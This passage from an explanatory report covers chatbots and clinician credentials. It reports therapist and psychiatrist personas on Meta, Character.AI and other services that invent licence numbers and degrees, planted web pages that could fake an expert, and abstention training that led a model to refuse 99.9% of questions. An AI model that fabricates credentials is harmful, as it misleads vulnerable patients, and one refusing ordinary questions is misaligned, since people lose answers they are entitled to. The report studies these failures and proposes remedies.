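The results also depend on which pages the search engine returns. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on questions such as whether stem cells can cure Alzheimer's disease. The researchers ran 540 queries for five cities and collected 5,025 links from the answers. Of these links, 23.4% were to businesses that sell treatments and 3.7% were to government and other public institutions.

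The share of links to for-profit providers was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. The choice of chatbot therefore has a large effect on which sources the user sees, at least for these questions.

The study counted sources, not false statements, and a clinic's own page can be the best source for some facts, such as the clinic's telephone number. But if the page describes the clinic's doctors as board certified, the clinic is vouching for its own staff, and linking to the page doesn't make the claim independent.

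The researchers asked only about stem cells, but 17.3% of the for-profit links, or roughly 200, went to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people. The researchers believe these clinics created pages about stem cells purely to appear in related search results.

The same method could promote a false expert. Suppose somebody invents a cardiologist called Dr Vale and publishes a clinic page, two directory profiles and a news article quoting the doctor. A search for Dr Vale may bring up only these four pages, whereas a search for a famous doctor would bring up thousands of genuine ones. The model might treat the agreement between the four pages as confirmation, even though one person wrote them all.

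The web already contains false claims about credentials and institutions. Axact backed its fictitious schools with fictitious accreditors, and in 2026 a news site quoted five EFF experts who don't exist. A chatbot that found one of the site's articles could repeat the false affiliation accurately and with a working link. Machine-written text makes such pages cheaper to produce, and a detail that one model invented could reach another model through a published page. Researchers do not seem to have measured how often chatbots repeat planted pages about false clinicians or institutions, so it isn't clear whether the problem is common or rare.

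Official registers are much harder to manipulate in this way. Dr Vale's inventor can publish any number of web pages but can't add an entry to the Ohio medical board's directory. The NPI registry offers less protection because providers supply most of its contents themselves, so a system that treats all government websites as equally reliable would rely on it too much.

### An experiment that would compare the web with a register

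No published experiment appears to have compared open web search with an official register on the same credential questions. The closest evidence, such as HalluHard and the test that gave models profiles of scientists, doesn't show how much less often a chatbot would report a lapsed licence as current if it could query the issuing board.

Washington State would be a convenient place to test this, because it publishes licence data daily and provides a query interface. Researchers could use the names of 300 people with active licences, 300 with expired or suspended licences, and 300 invented people. Some of the licences should have changed status within the past three months, so that old web pages would show the wrong status. The sample should also include common names, recent changes of surname and clinicians who rarely appear online.

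The same model would then answer the same questions about each person under four conditions:

1. from memory
2. with open web search
3. with the state register
4. with both

The test would use the register both as the source of correct answers and as one of the tools, which could make that tool look better than it is. To reduce this problem, a person should look up each real clinician by licence number on the day of the test, while the model receives only what a patient would know, such as a name, a profession and a town. The model could still fail by choosing the wrong person or misreading the entry.

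A single accuracy score would hide the most important differences, so the researchers should separately count lapsed licences reported as current, valid licences reported as missing, invented people accepted as real, and questions the model declined. They should also record whether the cited page came from the licensing authority. If the model reported none of the 300 lapsed or suspended licences as current, the researchers could be 95% confident that its true rate of this error was below about 1%. With only 20 such licences, the same result would put the limit at about 14%.

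The researchers would need a separate trial to test the effect of planted pages. False medical profiles on the live web could mislead real patients, so the researchers should add them to a private copy of a search index instead. They could create several pages for half of the invented clinicians and none for the others, then compare how often the model accepted each group as real.

The experiment should also ask for telephone numbers and current workplaces. The register will probably be more accurate about licence status, but a clinic's website may well be more up to date about where a doctor works. A system could then use each source for the facts on which it is more reliable.

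## Training models to withhold unsupported facts

A lookup doesn't always settle a fact. The register may be offline, or the Clearinghouse may refuse the request. A model then has to leave the fact out instead of filling it in from memory. Developers can train models to do this, but they can easily end up with a model that withholds almost everything.

### Examples of "I don't know"

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer gives the model questions with suitable replies, some of which are "I don't know", and adjusts its parameters to make those replies more likely. Choosing which questions should get "I don't know" is difficult because it depends on which ones the model can already answer correctly.

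R-Tuning first tests the model with questions to find out what it doesn't know. In the version that Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used for comparison in *TIAR*, the model answered each question 256 times. If every answer was wrong, the correct reply became "I don't know".

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with general-knowledge questions. Before training, the model answered 38.7% correctly and 55.3% wrongly, and declined the other 6.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers eliminated the abstentions and raised wrong answers to 60.0%. R-Tuning cut wrong answers to 18.4%, but correct answers also fell, to 24.8%. On a multiple-choice science test that wasn't part of the training, the R-Tuned model declined 87.8% of the questions, although the original model had answered 81.7% correctly.

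Supervised training can also have too little effect. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a search agent on examples of which 10%, 20% or 30% ended in a refusal. The agent refused 10.9%, 13.1% and 10.7% of test questions respectively, so tripling the share of refusals in training made almost no difference. A larger model wrote the examples, so the refusals may have reflected what that model couldn't find and taught the smaller agent little about its own limits.

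### When guessing pays

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For abstention, the program needs a score for each of three outcomes. Call the rewards C for a correct answer, A for an abstention and W for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering has the higher expected reward when

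p × C + (1 − p) × W > A, which means p > (A − W) ÷ (C − W)

| Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |

A guess at Dr A's licence number, with a 1-in-900,000 chance of being right, raises the model's expected score only in the first row. A guess at Dr A's medical school might be right 30% of the time, so it raises the expected score in the first two rows. A licence's status is much easier to guess. If 95% of the licences in the training questions are active, always answering "active" without looking anything up will raise the expected score in every row.

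The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with a false refusal. But even after choosing a threshold, a developer can't assume that training with the matching rewards will produce a model that follows it.

### How a reward of 0.05 led to 99.9% refusals

A refusal reward of 0.05 should, according to the formula, make a model refuse only when its chance of being right is below 5%. When Zhang and colleagues tried this reward, the model refused to answer 99.9% of the questions and answered none correctly.

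The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, which searched Wikipedia to answer questions that required combining several facts. Some versions went straight into reinforcement learning, which the researchers call training "from scratch". Others had a "cold start", in which they first learned from 5,000 worked examples of searching. The reinforcement learning used 5,000 questions for both kinds.

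The likely cause is the training algorithm, GRPO, which all four reinforcement-learning methods in this section use. GRPO has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, with seven wrong answers worth 0 and one refusal worth 0.05. The refusal then scores about +2.65 and each wrong answer about −0.38. If the refusal had been worth 1 instead of 0.05, the scores would be the same. The size of the refusal reward cancels out whenever a group contains only wrong answers and refusals.

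A model that is new to a task produces many such groups, and each pushes it towards refusing. Gao and colleagues found this pattern with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and called it the "abstention trap". In one of their tests, the model soon refused every question. It couldn't recover, because GRPO has nothing to compare in a group of identical refusals.

The cold-start models avoided the trap, presumably because they already gave enough correct answers. They still lost many of those answers as the fixed reward rose:

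| Start | Refusal reward | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | None | 49.3% | 1.7% | 49.0% |
| From scratch | Fixed at 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| From scratch | Adjusted | 45.9% | 24.6% | 29.5% |
| Cold start | None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Cold start | Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Cold start | Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 19.3% |
| Cold start | Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 13.3% |
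| Cold start | Adjusted | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

Adding unanswerable questions to the training data was no more reliable. When they made up 30% of the data, the model trained from scratch refused 52.2% of test questions, while the cold-start model refused 1.8%.

The "adjusted" rows show the researchers' remedy, which sets a separate refusal reward for each question. They first measure how often a model without abstention training gets the question right, and set any rate below 5% to 5%. Then they raise this rate to a power that they call the "courage" factor and subtract the result from 1. With a courage factor of 1, a question that the model gets right half the time has a refusal reward of 0.5. With a factor of 0.2, the reward falls to 0.13, because 0.5 to the power 0.2 is 0.87. A lower factor therefore encourages the model to answer rather than refuse. At 0.2, answering has a higher expected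 reward than refusing if the chance of being right is above roughly 25%.

The second part of the remedy compares the share of refusals in each training batch with the share that these estimates predict. Suppose the prediction is 40% but the model refuses 70% of the time. That is halfway from the prediction to refusing everything, so the refusal reward moves halfway to −1. A reward of 0.45 would become about −0.28, which is worse than the 0 for a wrong answer. If the model refuses too rarely, the reward rises towards 1 in the same way. This adjustment probably prevents the collapse, since a small positive reward alone does not.

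With the cold start and a courage of 0.2, the remedy produced 157 fewer wrong answers and 23 fewer correct ones per 1,000 questions than training without a refusal reward. The share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 66.2%. The remedy produced about as many wrong answers as the fixed reward of 0.2, but 41 more correct ones per 1,000 questions.

The results depend heavily on the courage factor. At a courage of 1, the model trained from scratch answered only 32.2% of questions correctly, and a smaller share of its attempted answers were correct than with no refusal reward. A developer would have to tune the factor for each new model and task. Zhang and colleagues tested only one model.

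They also warn that the method may teach a model to refuse more often on subjects where its knowledge is weaker, such as minority cultures. A chatbot trained this way might decline more questions about a doctor who trained in Lagos than about one who trained in Boston, even if the same state register lists both.

### KARL, TIAR and Abstain-R1

Three other methods from 2026 change the reward. KARL and TIAR estimate what the model knows from its answers during training, while Abstain-R1 uses questions labeled as answerable or unanswerable.

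| | KARL | TIAR | Abstain-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the reward | Abstaining earns +1 if every answer in the group is wrong or an abstention, and −1 if any is correct | Abstaining gets a bonus on hard questions and a deduction on easy ones | Abstaining earns more with a correct explanation, and −1 if the question is answerable |
| Models | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 3B |
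| Reinforcement-learning data | 19,200 general-knowledge questions | 656 factual questions | Pairs of maths problems, with about 30% of the questions unanswerable |
| Main gain | Wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 16.7% (Llama) | Better abstention score than fixed rewards on 17 of 31 datasets (Llama) | Refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1% |
| Correct answers | 42.7%, against 38.7% before training and 56.3% with training that ignored abstention | 72.6%, against 72.7% with fixed rewards | 57.2%, against 48.8% before training and 67.5% without unanswerable questions |

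Compared with similar training that didn't teach abstention, KARL lowered the share of correct answers by 13.6 percentage points and Abstain-R1 lowered it by 10.3. Both still produced more correct answers than the original model, but that comparison understates the loss from abstention because reinforcement learning also improves a model's answers in general.

KARL avoids the abstention trap by training in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a group of wrong answers and refusals has no effect on training. The second stage uses KARL's reward for every question. When Gao and colleagues used the plain reward for the whole first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour the model sometimes produces. KARL kept more correct answers than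 TruthRL, an earlier method with fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1. TruthRL got 34.9% right and 11.5% wrong on the same test.

TIAR starts from those fixed rewards, which make answering worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%. It calculates p̂, the share of the model's attempts at a question that are correct, and adds 1 − 2p̂ to the score of each abstention. This addition ranges from +1 when no attempt is right to −1 when all are. TIAR applies it after GRPO has compared the answers. When Pan and colleagues added it to the reward instead, it altered the group average and weakened the signal from rare correct answers, and accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

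The evidence for TIAR is weak. A method with no effect would win on at least 17 of 31 datasets about 36% of the time, ignoring ties. On the six datasets reported in detail, TIAR's abstention score averaged about 0.4 points higher than TruthRL's with Llama but about 0.7 points lower with Qwen. All of these results come from one training run per model. The claim that TIAR scores best in five of six categories holds only if a tie counts as best and leading with either model is enough.

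None of these rewards suits a question about whether a licence is active. A model that guesses at random between "active" and "expired" will be right at least once in eight attempts 99.6% of the time. KARL would then class the question as answerable by the model and penalise abstention. TIAR would add nothing for a model that is right half the time. With a courage of 0.2, the search-agent method would give a reward of 0.13 for a refusal, compared with an average of 0.5 for a guess. The methods should work much better for licence numbers, which a model can rarely guess correctly.

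### Saying what is missing

Unlike a bare "I don't know", a refusal that includes a reason shows the patient what to do next, such as naming a city or trying again later. It is also easier to check, because someone can compare the reason with the tool's output.

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) train a model to explain why it can't answer a question. One of their examples is a maths problem that asks for x² + y but never defines y. A bare "I don't know" earns a reward of 0.3. The model earns another 0.7 if it also points out that y is undefined, but nothing extra if it blames some other part of the problem. A small verifier model compares each explanation with a reference.

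Before training, the model declined unanswerable questions and correctly explained why only 0.6% of the time. Training raised this to 55.1%, compared with 46.5% for DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. The supervised examples that came first contributed more to this improvement than the extra 0.7 in the reward. The rate fell to 8.5% without the examples, but only to 50.2% without the extra reward. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit from well-written examples.

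About 19% of the trained model's refusals still gave a wrong reason. For credentials, a wrong reason could be as harmful as a wrong answer, for example if the model reported "no match" when the register was offline.

Abstain-R1's penalties would also need changing. On a question labelled answerable, a wrong answer scores 0 and a refusal scores −1, so guessing always scores better than refusing. Liang and colleagues chose this penalty to limit false refusals, which rose from 20.4% to 36.2% when they removed it. Their unanswerable questions leave out information that anyone would need to answer them. But Dr A's licence number exists, so a developer might label a question about it answerable, which would train the model to invent a number. The label should instead depend on whether the records given to the model contain the answer.

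### Where public models stand

AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures knowledge and abstention together. The current version has 3,000 questions and allows no tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The subjects include health, law, business and software engineering. It has three main measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
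- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.
- The index, now called the net score, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It gives no penalty for refusing, so it works like rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists these leaders:

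| Place | Accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max effort), 68% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 |
| 2 | Claude Fable 5.1 (extra-high effort), 67% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% | Command A+, 14% | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |

No model is in the top three for both accuracy and hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% of questions right and has a net score of 46, so it must get about 22% wrong, which leaves 10% for refusals and partial answers. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 69%. By the same calculation, Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. Per 1,000 questions, Carbon gives roughly 95 fewer correct answers than Fable 5.1 and 175 fewer wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a correct one.

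Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but its net score is outside the top three. Together, these results mean it can answer at most about 49% of the questions correctly. In an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, which a model can achieve by refusing to answer nearly every question.

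The hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly for which a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. It is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false, and it can rise sharply when a model makes only slightly more mistakes. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that accuracy rose from 65.4% for Fable 5 to 67.2% for its successor, Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. The share of all questions answered wrongly rose only from about 22% to about 24%, which roughly offset the gain in correct answers.

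A new model can improve on both hallucination rate and accuracy. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy was 4 points higher. So the trade-off between the two applies more within a given model than between successive generations.

### From trivia to licences

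None of these studies trained or tested models on clinicians' credentials. The most relevant evidence comes from tests of whether a model that learns to abstain on one subject also does so on another. Training Llama with KARL on general-knowledge questions cut its wrong answers on a biomedical test from 43.9% to 9.5% and slightly raised its correct answers, from 55.8% to 57.7%. With Qwen, wrong answers fell from 35.0% to 21.8%, and correct answers hardly changed. Abstention can therefore carry over to medical facts, but the training can also reduce correct answers. With TruthRL, Llama's correct answers on the same biomedical test fell by 16.8 points.

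Licence numbers may be easier to withhold than trivia in one respect, because most appear once or never in the training text. A model can therefore withhold every number it hasn't looked up and lose very few correct answers. Affiliations are harder, because a model may have learned a famous surgeon's hospital but only a vague association for a less famous colleague's.

Licence status is even harder because it changes. Consistent answers are a fairly good sign that a model knows a piece of trivia, but a model can be just as consistent about an outdated licence status. Pan and colleagues tested three models from late 2025 on questions whose answers go out of date. Of the questions the models should have declined, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 73.2%, GPT-5.2 declined 35.7% and Gemini 3 declined 19.6%. Newer models may do better, but a model that does well on stable facts won't necessarily be cautious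 about facts that change.

AA-Omniscience also tests models without tools, whereas a good credential checker would have access to a register and would mainly need to recognise when an entry doesn't answer the question. The search-agent study is closer to this, but its agents searched an encyclopedia, where finding nothing doesn't mean what "no match" means in a licence register.

### A training set built from register records

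A developer could train for this with records from an open register, such as Washington State's. The other studies used between 656 and 19,200 questions for reinforcement learning, or up to 50,000 pairs for Abstain-R1, so about 6,000 would be a reasonable start. A third could concern active licences, a third lapsed or suspended ones, and a third invented people. The examples should include all five results that a lookup can produce, with the same replies that a chatbot should give a patient. They should also include "active" entries from six months ago, which the model should report with their date and a warning that the status may have changed. In examples with no lookup, the model should offer to check and give no status or number from memory.

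The equal thirds matter because most real licences are active. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −4. If 95% of the examples were active, a model that ignored the entries and always output "active" would average 0.75 per question. With equal thirds, it would average about −2.33.

The developer should start from real records but replace the names and numbers in the training copies. Otherwise the model might memorise that a real nurse's licence was suspended, and repeat this after the board had lifted the suspension. The replacements should combine first names and surnames from the register, because the model could otherwise learn to reject unusual names without reading the result. The developer also needs to search the register to confirm that nobody has the same name as an invented person.

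Many training examples should come in pairs that differ in one detail. For instance, the status in the register entry might be "active" in one example and "expired" in the other, with the question and everything else unchanged. A model can get both right only by reading the status.

The label for each example should come from the register entry, not from whether the model guessed correctly. If the entry settles the question, a correct answer could score 1, a refusal −1 and a wrong answer −4. If it doesn't, a refusal with the right reason could score 1, a bare refusal 0.3 and any definite claim −4. Suppose the model is unsure which case applies. Let q be the probability that the entry settles the question and the model has read it correctly, and assume that otherwise the entry settles nothing. Answering then scores q − 4(1 − q) on average, and refusing with the right reason scores (1 − q)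 − q. Answering scores higher when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. If false refusals scored 0 instead of −1, the threshold would rise to about 83%.

The abstention trap should be less of a danger here than in tests of memory, because even a small model will often answer correctly when the answer is in the entry. Most groups will therefore contain a correct answer to compare with the refusals. The developer should still watch the refusal rate during training.

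The final test should use unaltered records of people outside the training set. It should cover at least one other state's register, because boards use different words for the same status. It should also include ordinary questions on other subjects, because a model that reads licence entries perfectly but declines most of a school science test, as the R-Tuned Llama did, would be little use as a general chatbot.

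## Chatbots that claim a licence of their own

Nobody needs a register to check a chatbot's claim that it is a licensed psychiatrist, because state boards license people and no chatbot holds a clinician's licence. Access to a register could make things worse, because a chatbot playing a doctor could look up a real doctor's licence number and give it as its own.

The fault lies in how the system treats an assigned role, or persona. When a company or user tells a model to be a therapist and somebody asks about its qualifications, the model writes what a therapist would plausibly reply. A novelist may want that, but a depressed person deciding whether to follow the advice needs to know that it doesn't come from a therapist.

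### Licensed psychologists on Instagram

Meta's AI Studio lets Instagram users create characters for other people to chat with. In April 2025 a reporter for the technology news site 404 Media told one of its therapist characters about being severely depressed, then asked about its credentials. The bot claimed a doctorate, certification by the American Board of Professional Psychology, more than ten years of experience and the licence number LP94372. It also suggested checking the number with a state licensing board, but this suggestion probably reassures more people than it prompts to check.

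A 404 Media reporter tried therapy bots for weeks, including some the reporter had made. According to the resulting article, *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists*, most of the bots made up licence numbers, degrees or private practices when pressed.

Meta then changed its safeguards so that chatbots asked whether they were licensed therapists gave a scripted reply that they were not licensed. In June, 404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say* reported that the script also appeared in chats with unrelated characters when somebody mentioned a "licensed therapist". That month four US senators, whose staff had reproduced many of the results, urged Meta to limit the deception.

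The Consumer Federation of America and 21 other groups also complained in June 2025, to the Federal Trade Commission and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state. Consumer Federation of America's *Complaint and Request for Investigation* (2025) covers both AI Studio and Character.AI, a website and app where users chat with characters that other users have created. The groups tested three therapist characters:

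- A popular Meta character gave licence details for Washington, D.C., New York and Maryland, and then for 33 other jurisdictions. It offered a "secure link" to proof, but the page did not exist.
- Character.AI's most popular therapist, with 46 million interactions, claimed a counselling licence but would not give the number. It said that a code of ethics forbade this, which is untrue.
- The groups made a "Trauma therapist" themselves and wrote in its description that it was unlicensed. It still claimed a North Carolina licence, gave the number 5255 and said that it was working on a Florida one. North Carolina's social work board listed nobody with that number.

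The "Trauma therapist" chatbot matters most for deciding who is at fault, because its false claim contradicted what its creator had written. A character's creator writes a short description and perhaps a greeting, and the company's model writes everything else. The groups used this case to argue that Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for content other people provide, should not protect the companies.

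However, the tester had asked a leading question. It requested the bot's licence numbers and added that the user "was glad to see you are a licensed therapist". Models often accept a false assumption in a question, so a neutral question might have produced a more accurate answer. (The complaint discusses this bot under Character.AI, while 404 Media placed it on Meta's platform.)

### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

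Pennsylvania set up a task force in February 2026 to look for chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots* (White, 2026) reports that the task force consisted of 12 employees of the Department of State, which oversees professional licensing, and had received 18 complaints by May.

On 1 May Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, alleging unlicensed practice of medicine. Hooper Lundy's *Pennsylvania Charges Character.AI with Unlicensed Practice of Medicine* describes the suit as the first by state regulators against a chatbot developer on these grounds.

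The evidence in the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) comes from one conversation. An investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." When the investigator reported feeling sad, empty and tired, the bot brought up depression and offered to book an assessment. Asked whether it could assess the need for medication, the bot replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor".

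The bot also claimed a medical education at Imperial College London, seven years of practice and full registration with the UK's General Medical Council. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, the bot claimed a licence there too and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid Pennsylvania medical licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April, but nobody has reported how many asked about a licence or believed the answer. After the state sued, a bot gave the television station WNEP a real doctor's licence number, according to a headline in *Governor Shapiro Sues Character.AI in First-of-Its-Kind Crackdown on AI Chatbots*, from the Pennsylvania Governor's Office.

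Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act prohibits any person from practising medicine, or offering to, without a valid licence. The state argues that Character Technologies broke this law by letting its chatbot pose as a doctor. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the case rests mainly on the chatbot's claim to a licence, the title "psychiatrist" and the invented licence number.

A Character.AI spokesperson told Bloomberg Law (*Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*) that the site's characters are fictional and intended for entertainment and role-playing. The company said every chat carries a prominent notice that the character is not a real person and that users should not rely on it for professional advice. The law firm Dechert sets out the resulting argument that a user who knows a conversation is fiction can't reasonably claim to have relied on it.

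That argument seems stronger against a patient who seeks damages than against Pennsylvania. The state wants an injunction, which the Act lets a court grant without proof that anyone was injured. The notices could still matter if the court asks whether the company presented Emilie as a doctor. In 2025 the Consumer Federation of America found that the notice on Character.AI's most popular therapist stayed on screen only for the first few messages.

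The state asked for a preliminary injunction, but no ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026. Character Technologies has gone bankrupt, and on 14 October a coalition of state attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy proceedings calling for protections for children and consumers in any sale of the business (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). A bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against a company, but federal law exempts many actions by governments enforcing their regulatory powers, so Pennsylvania may be able to continue its case. An order against the company would do little good, though, if a buyer could run the same characters without being bound by it.

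### The same answer from five other sites

In June 2026 White repeated the state's test on other companion and role-playing services for Spotlight PA, a nonprofit newsroom. White chose a ready-made doctor character or wrote a description to create one, listed some symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when White asked. Under the same circumstances, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed.

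The invented numbers varied in quality. "Dr. Jenna", a Talkie character with more than 37,000 "connectors", gave its licence number as 12345. The Replika character at first declined to give medical advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It gave a number only after White told the character that it was a doctor.

The Replika result is less worrying than the one from Talkie because a user who has just told a chatbot that it is a doctor should know where the idea came from. Someone who finds Dr. Jenna on Talkie's list of characters may not realise that a stranger made her up.

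Replika told White that it had never offered itself as a medical triage service and had "taken measures" to address valid concerns in Pennsylvania's lawsuit. Kindroid pointed to its terms of service, which describe its products as entertainment. It also explained that a model playing a physician invents a plausible licence number just as it would invent a patient's history, and that the model cannot query the state's register. The other three companies did not answer White's questions about safeguards.

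Kindroid's explanation is technically sound, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is unavoidable. The company could instruct or train its model to treat a question about a licence differently from a question about a fictional patient.

### What a professional role does to disclosure

*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025), a study from November 2025 that has since been revised, examines how often a role changes what a model says about itself. Diep tested 16 openly available models from seven developers, including Meta, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters.

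Each model received one of four professional roles, an instruction to be an AI assistant, or no instruction at all. It then answered four questions in a fixed order, about how it had acquired its knowledge, how it reasoned, what its limits were, and how it could justify its way of forming beliefs. It was never asked directly whether it was an AI. Fifty conversations for each combination of model and role produced 19,200 responses.

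Another AI model labelled each response by whether the chatbot acknowledged, directly or indirectly, being an AI. An acknowledgement counted as disclosure even if the chatbot otherwise stayed in character. The model's labels matched Diep's on 94.9% of the 177 responses that Diep also labelled by hand.

| Role | Responses that disclosed an AI |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| None | 99.8% |
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
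| Small-business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

Across the four professional roles, the models disclosed being an AI 36.2% of the time on average. They could describe themselves correctly, since they nearly always did so without a role. The rate was lowest, at 3.8%, when models playing a neurosurgeon were first asked how they had acquired their knowledge. For the financial adviser, the rate on the same question was 35.4%. In one conversation a model described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations.

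The differences between roles may not come from the professions themselves, because Diep used only one wording for each role. The neurosurgeon's prompt described a renowned surgeon with 25 years of experience at top medical centres, while the financial adviser's mentioned helping hundreds of clients. A more modest prompt for the neurosurgeon might have led to more frequent disclosure.

Choosing a larger model would not reliably solve the problem. The models' average disclosure rates across the professional roles ranged from 2.8% to 74.2%, and model size explained very little of this variation. Good results in one role also did not guarantee good results in another. Some models disclosed 55 to 69 percentage points more often as a financial adviser than as a neurosurgeon.

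Diep then changed the neurosurgeon's instructions and collected another 12,800 responses:

| Change to the instructions | Responses that disclosed an AI |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| "You are roleplaying as" in place of "You are" | 12.4% |
| Added "Always prioritize honesty" | 26.2% |
| Added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" | 66.6% |

A general appeal to honesty barely helped, perhaps because a model can be honest about medicine while giving a false biography. The specific sentence nearly tripled disclosure, but the change varied by model, from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 89.5. Disclosure rose by more than 10 points in 12 of the 16 models. A third of the responses still contained no disclosure.

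Telling the model that it was playing a role made it less likely to mention being an AI. This is a problem for companies that defend their characters as fiction, because a user can't count on the character to repeat what is in the terms of service.

The study has two important gaps as evidence about licences. First, a response without disclosure does not necessarily contain a fabricated credential, since it might discuss surgery without giving any biography. Second, none of the questions was about licences. "Are you licensed in Pennsylvania?" fits the instruction "If asked about your true nature" much better than a question about reasoning, so the instruction might work better there. A company could test this cheaply by putting that question to its own characters a few hundred times.

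### Keeping the fiction and dropping the licence

A chatbot may properly claim to be a doctor when it is playing a character. A novelist may need a surgeon who lies about a suspended licence, a medical student may want to rehearse a difficult call to a senior consultant, and a credentialing clerk could practise questioning an applicant with forged papers. The claims in these cases can be worded exactly like Emilie's, so a remedy that looks only at wording will either block legitimate role-play or allow chatbots to mislead patients.

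One remedy is a fixed rule that lets the model play a doctor but makes it drop the role when a user sincerely asks about its licence or seeks advice about real symptoms. Diep's results suggest that stating the rule in the model's instructions would not be reliable enough, so developers should also train the model to follow it. They could use pairs of conversations in which the user asks the same question, once after outlining a novel and once after describing their own depression.

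The model will sometimes misjudge which kind of conversation it is in. A student can tell it to carry on if it interrupts a rehearsal, but if it stays in character with a patient, the patient may take a prescription drug on the advice of a surgeon who doesn't exist. If staying in character with a sincere user does nine times as much harm as a needless interruption, the model should drop the role whenever the chance that the user is sincere exceeds 10%.

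The rule should also distinguish between the person who created a character and the person talking to it. Emilie's creator presumably knew that Emilie was fictional, but the people who later found the character by searching for "psychiatry" may not have. Only the current user's messages can show that the user wants fiction.

An output filter is easier to build. It could block every licence number that a character gives as its own, which would have stopped Emilie's number, Dr. Jenna's 12345 and the North Carolina therapist's 5255. For fiction, it could substitute an obviously invented number, as films do with 555 telephone numbers, so the clerk's exercise could continue.

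But such a filter would miss claims that don't include a number. Emilie's reference to its "remit as a Doctor" would pass, as would the therapist that invoked a code of ethics. A filter triggered by phrases such as "licensed therapist" would catch more of these, but Meta's script shows the drawback. Someone who asks a cooking character how to find a licensed therapist could receive an irrelevant denial instead of help, and a novelist could not write the scene.

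Companies can also limit which personas people create. Character.AI already blocked some characters, such as Superman and Adolf Hitler, and the Consumer Federation of America wanted it to block mental health providers, doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals too. That wider ban would have removed Emilie, but it would also remove the student's consultant and the novelist's surgeon.

It would also leave gaps. White turned a Replika character into a doctor during the conversation, and the "Trauma therapist" claimed a licence although its description said it had none. A narrower limit might lose less by allowing doctors in stories but rejecting descriptions that invite a real consultation, such as "I'm a licensed CBT therapist" or "You are her patient".

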